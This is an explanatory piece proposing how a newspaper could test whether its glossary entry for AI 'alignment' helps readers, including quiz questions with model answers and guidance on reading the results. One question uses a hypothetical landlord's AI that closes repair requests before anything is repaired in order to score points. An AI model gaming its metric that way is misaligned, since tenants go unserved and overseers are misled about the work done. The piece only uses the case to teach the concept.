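A newspaper could test its glossary entry for "alignment" on readers. Everyone would read the same short news report, which uses the word several times without defining it. Half of them, chosen at random, would also see the entry beside the report without having to click. The text would then disappear, and everyone would answer four questions in a fixed order, without going back.

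| Outcome | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the term | Which of these four terms appeared in the report? | "Alignment" (the other three did not appear) |
| Recalling the definition | What does "alignment" mean in news about AI? | Making AI pursue the goals its developers or users intend |
| Following an argument | A landlord's AI system earns points for closing repair requests quickly, and starts closing them before anyone has repaired anything. Why might a more capable version not solve this alignment problem? | It would still pursue the wrong goal, perhaps more effectively |
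| Judging a disputed claim | "Nobody can guarantee that AI is aligned, so AI will wipe out humanity." Does the conclusion follow? Why, or why not? | No, with a relevant reason, such as that people might correct a fault in time |

The landlord example is new to both groups, so readers cannot answer by copying the entry. Readers neither gain nor lose marks on the last question for being worried about AI. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can still see that "no guarantee" does not mean "will". To avoid rewarding scepticism towards only one side, the editor could give half of each group a company's claim instead: "Our AI passed its alignment tests, so it cannot do serious harm." A good answer might point out that tests can miss a fault or that a criminal could use an aligned system.

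Whoever marks the written answers should not know which group each answer came from. With 200 readers in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two percentages is about ten points, so a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance. A large news site could find that many volunteers in a day, but volunteers for a test about AI may already know more about it than other readers.

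| Result for readers who saw the entry | Likely meaning | What the editor could do |
|---|---|---|
| No better, with low scores in both groups | They skipped the entry or could not follow it | Shorten it and put the definition first |
| No better, with high scores in both groups | They already knew the term, or the report made it clear | Leave the entry out of similar reports |
| Better only at recognition | The word stuck but its meaning did not | Rewrite the definition in plainer words |
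| Better at recognition and recall | They can repeat the definition but not use it | Add an example and the missing step |
| Better at everything except judgement | They can follow an argument but not weigh it | Say who disputes the claim and why |
| Better at all four | The entry works beside this report | Try it with a different report |

Readers might also do better on the landlord question than on recall. That would suggest they had learned from the entry's example but forgotten the definition's wording, which is a good result for a newspaper even though those readers would fail a vocabulary test.

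The most worrying result would be that readers judge the claim worse but feel more confident. To detect this, the editor could ask people how sure they were of their last answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. If readers who saw the entry were surer but no better at judging the claim, that would be the easiness effect, and the editor could try adding a sentence on what remains unknown. Earlier warnings of this kind only partly worked, so the editor would need to test the revised entry on new readers.
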